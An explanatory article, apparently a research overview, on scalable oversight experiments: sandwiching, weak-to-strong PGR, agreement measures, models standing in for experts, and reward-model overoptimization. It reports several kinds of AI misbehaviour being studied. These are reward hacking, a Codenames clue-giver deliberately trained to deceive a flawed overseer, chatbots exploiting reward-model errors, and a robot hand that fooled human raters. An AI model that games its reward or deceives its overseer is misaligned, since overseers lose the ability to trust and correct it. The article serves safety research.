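# Stronger AI models as the expert in oversight experiments

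## What is an oversight experiment, and what does the expert do in it?

An oversight experiment tests whether a person or an AI model can supervise an AI system that is better at the task than its supervisor. The supervisor, or overseer, judges the system's answers or supplies the feedback that trains it. Researchers then compare those judgements with a reference, a set of answers or verdicts they treat as correct. In the original proposal, human specialists were to supply the reference. Published experiments have often taken it from the answer key of an existing test instead, and many now take it from an AI model stronger than the overseer.

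Oversight experiments exist because of a weakness in how developers train chatbots. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater could tell whether the program follows its instructions or is safe to run. Methods meant to keep working when raters can't judge the output unaided are usually called scalable oversight. An overseer might question the model in conversation or watch two copies of it debate.

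Such a method is hard to test, because an overseer who cannot check an answer also cannot tell whether the method led to the right one. So the test has to use a task where someone else can check the answers that the overseer cannot.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, turned this into a procedure. Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started with the example of health advice. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on vast amounts of text about illness and might have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. She asked how people who understand less about medicine than the model could get the best available advice out of it, and how they would know that they had. She restricted the question to what she called fuzzy tasks, which no simple program can score.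 Go does not qualify, because a simple program can determine who won.

Her method, which she called sandwiching, is to pick a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, and then help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. In one of her examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot code try to get the same performance from it. In another, people fluent in both English and French train a translation model, and then people who speak only one of the two languages try to get equally good translations from it.

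Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the three tiers in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts at the bottom understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill they need to do it reliably. The model in the middle has most of what the task requires but does not reliably use it. The experts at the top can judge the work properly, and they take part only at the end of each round. Until then, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorsed the same rule and regretted not stressing it more. Without the rule the exercise is too easy because, as one commenter pointed out, anybody can get expert medical advice from a model by training it on a large amount of expert medical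 advice.

### Three jobs for one expert

The word "expert" covers three separate jobs in this design.

One of the expert's roles is to supply labels for a comparison model. In Cotra's coding example, engineers provide demonstrations and feedback to train a well-supervised version of the model. If the version trained by non-experts does worse, the researchers can attribute the shortfall to the supervision. Without the comparison, they could not rule out that the model was unable to do the task.

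The expert's accuracy is also the standard for judging the non-experts. A team of non-experts that reaches 75% accuracy has done very well if experts reach 78%, but much less well if experts reach 98%.

The expert's remaining job is to score the overseer's verdicts, marking each acceptance or rejection right or wrong. This is probably the job most people picture when they hear that an experiment "used experts".

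A panel of specialists could do all three jobs, but in practice different sources often do them. It matters which source did which job, because errors in the training labels weaken the comparison model, while errors in the scoring key cause correct overseers to be marked wrong.

### The first experiment had no experts in it

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first small experiment on this plan. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, with five people working on each. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which call for specialised knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had only five minutes. In both tasks, they could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant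 that often got things wrong.

| Accuracy, % | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model together did better than either alone, scoring about ten points above the model's best result. The participants were still sometimes too trusting. When their pooled vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

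No expert took part. Bowman and colleagues scored answers with the key that came with each test, which they acknowledge is a relaxation of Cotra's design. They took the success level for each test from other researchers' papers. The 90% for MMLU is what the test's creators assumed a committee of specialists would score, whereas the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who answered without the time limit, so the "expert" there is an ordinary careful reader with half an hour. Nobody trained a comparison model on expert labels.

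Two other choices affect how far to trust the numbers. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a truly superior system would, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers also dropped one person from each of the two groups of five because they scored 84% and 89% without help, above the model's best, and the experiment needs participants who are weaker than the model. Dropping them was reasonable, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

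Later work has found this simple baseline hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges in which more elaborate protocols gave no overall advantage over letting the judge consult a strong model freely. Its authors knew of no published test in which any protocol had done better with human judges and a modern frontier model.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, removed the humans from the experiment itself and gave the field its most common yardstick. They let a small model stand in for the weak human overseer and trained a large model on the small one's labels. The procedure yields three numbers:

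- Weak performance is the accuracy of the small model, which the researchers first trained on correct labels.
- Weak-to-strong performance is the accuracy of the large model after training on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
- The strong ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the bottom number to the top one that the method covers:

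$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 72% after training on the small one's labels, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) writes the same ratio in terms of error, as the supervisor's error minus the student's, divided by the supervisor's error minus that of a student trained on the true labels. The two versions are equal when error is one minus accuracy.

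On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. With an extra training term that rewards confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80% of it. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

The ceiling in these experiments came from real labels, so two of the expert's jobs, training the comparison model and setting the level of success, relied on the same data. The experiments also used real labels to score the results. Burns and colleagues note that they used these labels for measurement, and that nobody will have them for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

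PGR can be computed for human overseers by using the expert's accuracy as the ceiling. The averages in the table above then give 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for timed QuALITY. But the MMLU ceiling is assumed, and if specialists would actually score 85%, the same answers would give a PGR of 0.65. A PGR is therefore only as reliable as its ceiling, and small changes in the scores can change it a lot when the ceiling is just above the floor.

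A high PGR can also be specific to one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to invent better training methods for a pair of small open models. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

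### Measures of agreement

The overseer often gives a verdict on each item, such as "sound" or "flawed". Raw agreement is then the share of items on which the overseer's verdict matches the reference. This measure is simple to understand but easily inflated, because two raters who both say "sound" most of the time will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is estimated from how often each rater uses each verdict. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can be used with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or more and draw only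 tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

F1 measures only how well the overseer finds one kind of item. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the overseer's "flawed" verdicts that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's flawed items that the overseer catches).

Suppose the reference marks 20 answers out of 100 as flawed. Overseer A also flags 20, and 10 of them are among those the reference marked. Overseer B passes everything without looking.

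| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | F1 on flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 80% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Overseer B | 80% | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |

Raw agreement cannot distinguish a mediocre checker from someone who isn't paying attention. None of the four measures can show that the reference itself is right, because all four count an item as a success when the overseer and the reference make the same mistake.

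### Why researchers replace the expert

Cost is the most obvious reason. Bowman and colleagues paid at least $20 an hour to participants who needed no specialist training, and collected answers to only 100 questions in each condition. Specialists who must read long, technical work cost more. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without software expertise could steer a model towards the website they had in mind. They judged that reviewing whole codebases would be too costly and that ordinary bugs could too easily distort the results, so they scored the written requirements instead. In the large runs, a language model did the scoring.

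Delay matters at least as much to anyone developing a method, since each new version needs a new round of marking. Burns and colleagues count fast feedback among the main advantages of leaving humans out. Wen and colleagues let their agents send predictions to a scoring server without limit during 800 hours of combined work, and no panel of specialists could have marked the predictions fast enough.

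Some tasks have almost no experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that specialists become narrower as problems get harder. A cardiologist, for example, may confidently rule out a heart condition but be unable to name the right diagnosis. The paper's method therefore uses labels that mark options as wrong. Even this may expect too much of experts on open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when a hard research question is broken into parts, human experts will still disagree on some of them, such as how much weight one experiment deserves.

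Cotra had already asked in 2021 what would happen once a model surpassed every human at some fuzzy task, leaving no human experts above it in the sandwich. For a stock-picking model, one of her suggestions was to give AI assistance to both top analysts and ordinary people, and see whether the two groups train models that behave alike. Another was to wait a year and see which stocks went up.

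## How is an experiment built when a model plays the expert?

Researchers have used language models in place of both the non-expert and the expert in sandwiching experiments. A weak model standing in for the non-expert may not behave like a human overseer, but researchers can still mark its verdicts against a correct key. When a strong model stands in for the expert, its judgments serve as the key, so the key may be wrong.

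### A weaker model as the non-expert

Researchers proposed the weak stand-in first, in 2022, to speed up experiments, and called the method artificial sandwiching. An experiment with human annotators usually took several weeks to set up, while a run between two models took a few hours, so a team could try many versions of a protocol and save its human participants for the promising ones. A small chatbot might judge a debate between two larger ones about exam questions, or a model that can only read short texts might question one that has read a long document. Researchers would still check the answers against an answer key.

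One problem raised in the proposal is that two sizes of the same chatbot differ in ability but may not have different goals in any interesting sense. If they don't, the weak model's best strategy is to ask the strong one to do the task and accept whatever it returns. Blind trust would then score highest, so the designer has to build in some conflict between the two models.

A debate experiment can give one side the wrong answer to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and weaker ones as stand-ins for human judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI tries to convince the judge. When they assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random, debate did better on every task. When they let the AIs choose which answer to argue for, the judges still accepted wrong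 answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

Training can create the conflict too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a small Google model, 2.5 Flash Lite, judges the answers of the stronger 2.5 Flash. Its verdicts set the stronger model's reward, so the stronger model gains from convincing the judge even when its answer is wrong. A program also compares each final answer with a stored one, and the researchers track how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the program's. They count a falling correlation as reward hacking, or earning more reward without doing the task better.

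### Weak judges with a real answer key

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic states whether it agrees, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. No model has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The conflict comes instead from the strong models' own failures, since they solved only 61% to 74% of the tasks.

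The final score uses tests and hidden answers, not any model's opinion, to determine which solutions are correct. A solution to one of the 976 programming problems is correct if it passes a set of tests, and a solution to one of the 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 is correct only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and had no effect in the other two.

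The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In those pairings the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, about what it would have been if the judge had copied the critic every time, so the scores alone can't rule out blind trust. Reviews of the transcripts provide better evidence. They showed that these judges had verified the solution themselves in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, adding a critic cut the share the judge had verified itself from 67–82% to 16–31%, because the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said.

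Even this key depends partly on models, because language models wrote the tests for the programming problems. Tests can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, the transcripts revealed tests that did not match the written task, so the team audited the tests and built a corrected set. A faulty test is still easier to deal with than a faulty opinion, because anyone can rerun it and see why a program failed.

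A project built on the party game Codenames used a reference that cannot be wrong, because there is nothing to know beyond the rules of the game. One player, a small language model in training, gives a clue meant to point to several good words on the board. The other player is a fixed program that guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses before stopping. The overseers are short Python functions with deliberate faults, such as ignoring some of the bad words. The reference overseer is a function without those faults.

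With such a reference, the researchers could train the clue-giver to deceive. Its reward was

$$R = R_o + \alpha\,(R_o - R_r)$$

where $R_o$ is the flawed overseer's reward, $R_r$ is the reference overseer's, and $\alpha$ sets how much the model gains from a gap between them. When the overseer ignored one of four bad words and $\alpha$ was 0.375, the true score fell by about 0.65 while the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05. It took a worse fault and twice the incentive to get a visible effect when the model also had to list the words its clue was aimed at. This kind of stress test needs a reliable reference. If the reference made mistakes, the same formula would also pay the model for clues that the reference wrongly marked down.

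### What a model expert can take over

An early proposal for chess used programs for all three tiers. A strong engine such as AlphaZero would be the expert, a copy of it that sometimes plays a random or losing move would be the assistant, and an engine trained on fewer games would be the non-expert. The result of a chess game still provides a check on the expert. Few tasks outside games have rules as complete as those of chess, and a medical answer or a software plan has no such result to check against, so it matters a great deal how many parts of the experiment the model expert controls.

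The most limited job for a model playing the expert is labelling training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the weak-to-strong design to reward models, which learn to score answers, and trains the ceiling model on gold labels. For preferences, gold labels are normally human choices between two answers. If a stronger model made those choices instead, the ceiling would measure how much the student can learn from that model.

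As long as a separate key scores the test answers, labelling errors mainly lower the ceiling, which makes the overseer look better. If bad labels lowered the ceiling in the earlier PGR example from 80% to 76% and the other scores stayed the same, PGR would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

In other experiments, the expert model only scores the outcome and doesn't supply the training labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a very small model on 30% of a set of human preferences, had it label the rest, and trained a larger model on those labels, giving more weight to the confident ones. A separate, pretrained reward model then compared the larger model's answers with its answers from before preference training. By this measure, the larger model did better than when it was trained entirely on human labels.

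People chose the dataset and supplied the original labels, but the reward model alone decided what counted as better. So the small annotator may have produced cleaner data than people did, or its labels may simply have been closer to the reward model's taste. The score can't separate the two explanations. (Larger reward models have the same power in the gold-model experiments.)

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its scoring model less freedom. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the image, the user's question, a label for how risky the request is and a reference response. It decides whether the trained model is gaming its reward, for instance by refusing a request that the reference response answers normally. The judge does not set the risk label or write the reference response, although it can misread them. The researchers use the judge only for evaluation,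 so the trained model cannot adapt to it.

When the same model supplies the training signal and scores the result, a student that learns the model's mistaken preferences will score higher for it. Even if the researchers choose the tasks, nothing else in the experiment can reveal the mistake. Some teams therefore add a panel of frontier models that took no part in training.

The model may also write the task or the rubric, which determines what the experiment measures. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones on benchmarks including HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Without examples to follow, Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics that captured the general intent but missed many of the fine-grained clinical criteria. A judge could apply such a rubric perfectly and still overlook what a doctor would check first. Giving the model even randomly chosen example rubrics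 helped noticeably. When a model writes the rubric, only the source material that researchers give it is outside its control.

### A worked example: specifying a website

Zhou and colleagues gave models almost every part in their website experiment. They avoided the problem of blind trust by giving the weak model a goal that the strong one could not see. The strong model had to find out what the user wanted before it could be of much use. Each test case went through six steps:

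1. The researchers collected the interface components of a real website, and a language model with web search added public information about it.
2. A model turned this material into a requirements document covering the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed, business rules and user experience. The experiment treats this document as the user's true intent.
3. The researchers synthesised a vague opening request, along the lines of wanting to build a recipe-sharing platform.
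4. DeepSeek-R1 played the user. Its prompt contained the whole target document, along with instructions to act as an entrepreneur whose technical understanding is at about high-school level. It could pick or rank options, or reply that it didn't know or didn't care.
5. The supervised model questioned the user one topic at a time, revised the remaining topics after each round and finally wrote its own requirements document.
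6. A language model broke the target document into a rubric of single requirements. Qwen3-235B then scored the new document on each one, giving 1 for an explicit mention, 0.5 for an insufficient description and 0 for nothing.

Qwen3-235B plays the expert, but it isn't obviously stronger than GPT-5, one of the models whose work it graded. Its advantage is the information in the rubric, which states what the user wanted.

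The real website is the only part that no model produced, and it has no further influence on the score after the second step. If the model that wrote the target document invented a feature, the simulated user's preferences would include that feature and the rubric would include points for it, so a mistake in the document doesn't necessarily lower anyone's score.

The researchers compared their method with free conversation and with coding tools that ask no questions. Each score is the share of requirements met across 37 test cases.

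| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The structured questions scored highest with all three models. The headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554 with structured questions, and the abstract of the conference version, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, still reports it. This comparison is generous, because Gemini scored lower with free conversation than with the tool that asks nothing. Compared with that tool, the improvement is 19%. The size of the improvement also depends on how the scores are averaged. A plain mean of Gemini's scores on the five parts of the document gives 0.403 for free conversation and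 0.528 for structured questions, an improvement of 31%.

The scoring rule probably helps the method too. The judge doesn't deduct points for features the user never asked for, so a document that covers more has an advantage, and the prompts behind the structured questions explicitly call for a complete and advanced plan.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask the questions. One reward came from the simulated user and penalised questions that got the reply "don't care". They also tried adding an "expert reward", which includes the score against the target document. The same kind of score measured the final result, so with this reward a model was both training the system and grading it.

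They trained on only two of the document's five parts. Training with the user's reward alone raised the average over all five from 0.532 to 0.536, and adding the expert reward raised it to 0.559. On the three untrained parts, the average fell from 0.500 to 0.487 with the user's reward alone but rose to 0.518 with both rewards. The user's reward did slightly better on untrained parts when GPT-5 wrote the documents, so the evidence that a non-expert's feedback is enough is mixed.

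### How the researchers checked their models

To test the judge, Zhou and colleagues had three models score the same 80 cases. Agreement was 0.874 between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, 0.897 between Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.901 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Swapping the judge would probably not have changed the results much. This agreement doesn't show that the judges were right, since language models often make the same mistakes and no person graded the same documents for comparison. The researchers report the figures only as agreement scores, and if they are raw agreement, some of it is due to chance.

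Human annotators checked the rubrics for these cases and found only 0.5% of the criteria unreasonable. This is good evidence that the model rarely wrote nonsense, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because an annotator who reads a sensible criterion has no reason to notice a missing one. The model extracts the criteria from a document instead of inventing them, which gives some protection against omissions, though a model also wrote that document.

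The check on the simulated user is weaker than it looks. For 272 samples, human annotators read a target document and an unfinished conversation, then gave the user's next answer. They agreed with each other at 0.722, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them at 0.677. These scores are close, but the researchers compared the simulator only with answers on which the annotators agreed. If the 0.677 refers to those answers, as their description implies, DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on nearly a third of the questions where the annotators were unanimous. Another person would probably have done better on these relatively clear cases.

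The annotators were also playing a role, and they had the requirements in front of them. Real clients often can't say what they want until they see it, and comparing single answers can't test whether the simulator can reproduce this behavior. Some models also struggle to play someone ignorant. The team chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because GPT-5 and Claude failed to give the "don't know" and "don't care" replies that the role required.

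One hired non-expert used the system with GPT-5 on ten cases, again working from given requirements. The alignment score rose as the interview went on, so a person can at least complete the interview and benefit from more of it. The study had only one participant and no free conversation for comparison, so it can't show how much of the advantage over the other methods would remain with real users.

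Finally, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents, and a model judge and human judges scored the sites. The baseline sites came from documents written without any questions.

| Judge | Baseline | Structured questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.338 | 0.656 | 0.319 |
| Human | 0.453 | 0.520 | 0.067 |

Both the human judges and the model judge found an improvement, but the human judges' gain is about a fifth of the model's. The people scored only sites that could be deployed, so the two rows may not cover the same sites. Leaving out broken sites could explain why people scored the baseline higher than the model did, but it less easily explains why they scored the new method lower.

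## What did experiments with a larger reward model as the gold standard find?

Researchers began treating a larger model's judgments as the truth because of a problem in chatbot training. People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so a reward model trained on a sample of their choices scores the answers instead. Training the chatbot to get higher scores improves its answers at first. Later the answers get worse while the scores keep rising, because the chatbot has learned to give answers that the reward model overrates. This is called overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

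Developers had often noticed the effect by 2022, but measuring it carefully takes many human ratings, because the differences in quality are small and plotting a curve requires many points. To avoid collecting so many ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### A 6-billion-parameter stand-in for people

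Gao and colleagues called the large model the gold model and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. It was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

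In the terms of a sandwiching experiment, the proxy is the overseer, because its scores determine which answers another model gives. The gold model supplies the overseer's training labels and also scores the outcome.

The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model wrote n answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write answers with high proxy scores.

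They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the original. The divergence is 0 when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. For best-of-n selection they calculated it from n alone, with log as the natural logarithm:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these two formulas fitted the average gold score:

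$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the original model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The subscripts stand for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimization reduces the gain. The researchers fitted both coefficients to their data, and the values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data.

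Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n selection, round numbers chosen for illustration. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where KL is 4 and n is about 147, and the height of the peak is α²/4β = 1. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
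| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 10 answers already yields most of the available gain. Going from 147 answers to 60,000, about 400 times as many, loses a third of that gain. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who sees only that score has no sign that anything is wrong.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further in KL for the same gain, so they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

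They found the formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. That is good evidence for the shape of the curve, at least in this setup.

### What makes overoptimization better or worse

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's. This last result comes from only two sizes of language model.

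Gao and colleagues suggest different causes for the two coefficients. Some of a proxy's errors are random noise, so picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for errors that raise the score. This makes the gain smaller than the proxy score suggests, which affects α, but under simple assumptions about the noise it can't make the answers worse. They attribute the actual decline, and so most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

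The reinforcement learning formula also predicts a benefit from continuing to collect labels. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh labels for each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, and the total exceeds that of a single run by $\beta d \log k$. The researchers left testing this prediction to others.

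They also had no neat rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

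$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Optimizing much beyond K ≈ log M risks overoptimization, and more data pays off very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%.

With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the measured peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form, although tests with the larger proxies favored the square root. The gains are best cases because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to decide where to stop, which a developer without a gold model would have to guess.

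### Reservations about human raters

Gao and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to people. The main limitation they name is that the setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, which fooled the people rating it. This kind of failure can't occur in the gold-model setup because the label is correct by definition.

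They also warn that the results might not transfer because reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same sort of answer, a chatbot can exploit this without lowering its gold score. The measured curve would then probably peak later than a curve based on human ratings, and a developer who relied on it would optimize for too long. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which makes shared quirks less likely, but they too leave human preferences to future work.

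Gao and colleagues also expected that the formulas might break down for models powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They did not think their own models were that powerful.

### A large model as labeller, with an answer key for the score

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also used a large reward model to supervise small ones, but they scored the results with an answer key rather than the large model. They compared two ways of training a reward model to recognize correct solutions to math problems. Under outcome supervision, the reward model learns from a label on each solution as a whole, usually based on whether its final answer is correct. Under process supervision, it learns from a label on every step up to the first mistake. To test a reward model, the researchers had it choose among many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems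 and checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct.

The researchers first ran the comparison with labels from people, who marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a model based on GPT-4. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, and it beat the outcome-supervised model however many solutions they chose from. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% when choosing from 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model.

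The two models had trained on different solutions, though. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many solutions, and the other model's were mostly wrong ones that the researchers had picked because they looked convincing. A matched comparison would have needed far more human labelling than they could afford. So they used the large step-checking model to label solutions for small reward models, whose base models had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. The large model labelled a step as wrong if it assigned more than a 20% probability to the step being wrong.

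The small reward models trained on identical sets of solutions, and only the labels differed:

- For process supervision, the large model labelled each step up to the first one it judged wrong.
- For outcome supervision by the large model, it passed a solution only if it judged every step correct.
- For outcome supervision by the answer key, a solution passed if its final answer was right.

Process supervision did best at every amount of data. More surprisingly, training on the large model's judgments of whole solutions worked better than training on labels from the answer key, even though the final score was also based on the answer key. Checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach it through bad reasoning, and the large model rejects some of them.

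This design gives stronger evidence than one in which the gold model both labels and scores, because the large model's labelling mistakes can weaken the result but can't make a wrong final answer count as right. The two kinds of supervision also ranked in the same order in the experiment with human labels. Some faulty solutions still pass the answer key, but that should, if anything, favor the reward models trained on it.

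The other well-known result from these experiments has weaker support. Lightman and colleagues tested a form of active learning, which means choosing the examples that will teach the most. A small model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and they selected the ones it rated highest, reserving 80% of the selection for solutions with wrong final answers. The large model then labelled the selected solutions. Based on the slopes of fitted lines, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions, though the largest run fell slightly below the trend.

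The researchers did not test the 2.6 figure with human labels. They used a similar strategy when they collected those labels, but could not afford a second collection without it for comparison. The figure also measures the saving in solutions labelled, not in labelling time. A person probably needs longer to label a subtle mistake than an obvious one, whereas a model does not, so the saving in paid hours could well be smaller.

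### Noisy labels and ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. They point out that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, whereas a gold model's labels are always consistent, so they also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random.

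They tested whether several proxies are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data with different random starting points and combined the scores in three ways. The first was the plain average. The second was the lowest of the five scores, so an answer does well only if every proxy gives it a high score. The third was the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the five scores.

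With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but the plain average overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL divergence penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its final score was considerably worse. Four or five proxies were about enough, since performance hardly changed from four to five.

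Random flips are a mild version of human disagreement. They have no pattern, so a proxy can't learn anything from them that a chatbot could exploit. If raters consistently favor confident or detailed answers, all five proxies will learn the same bias and give the same inflated scores, and penalizing disagreement between the proxies will not help. The experiment shows that ensembles protect against errors that differ between proxies, but it includes few of the errors that human raters would pass on to every proxy.

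### Replacing the gold model with GPT-4o

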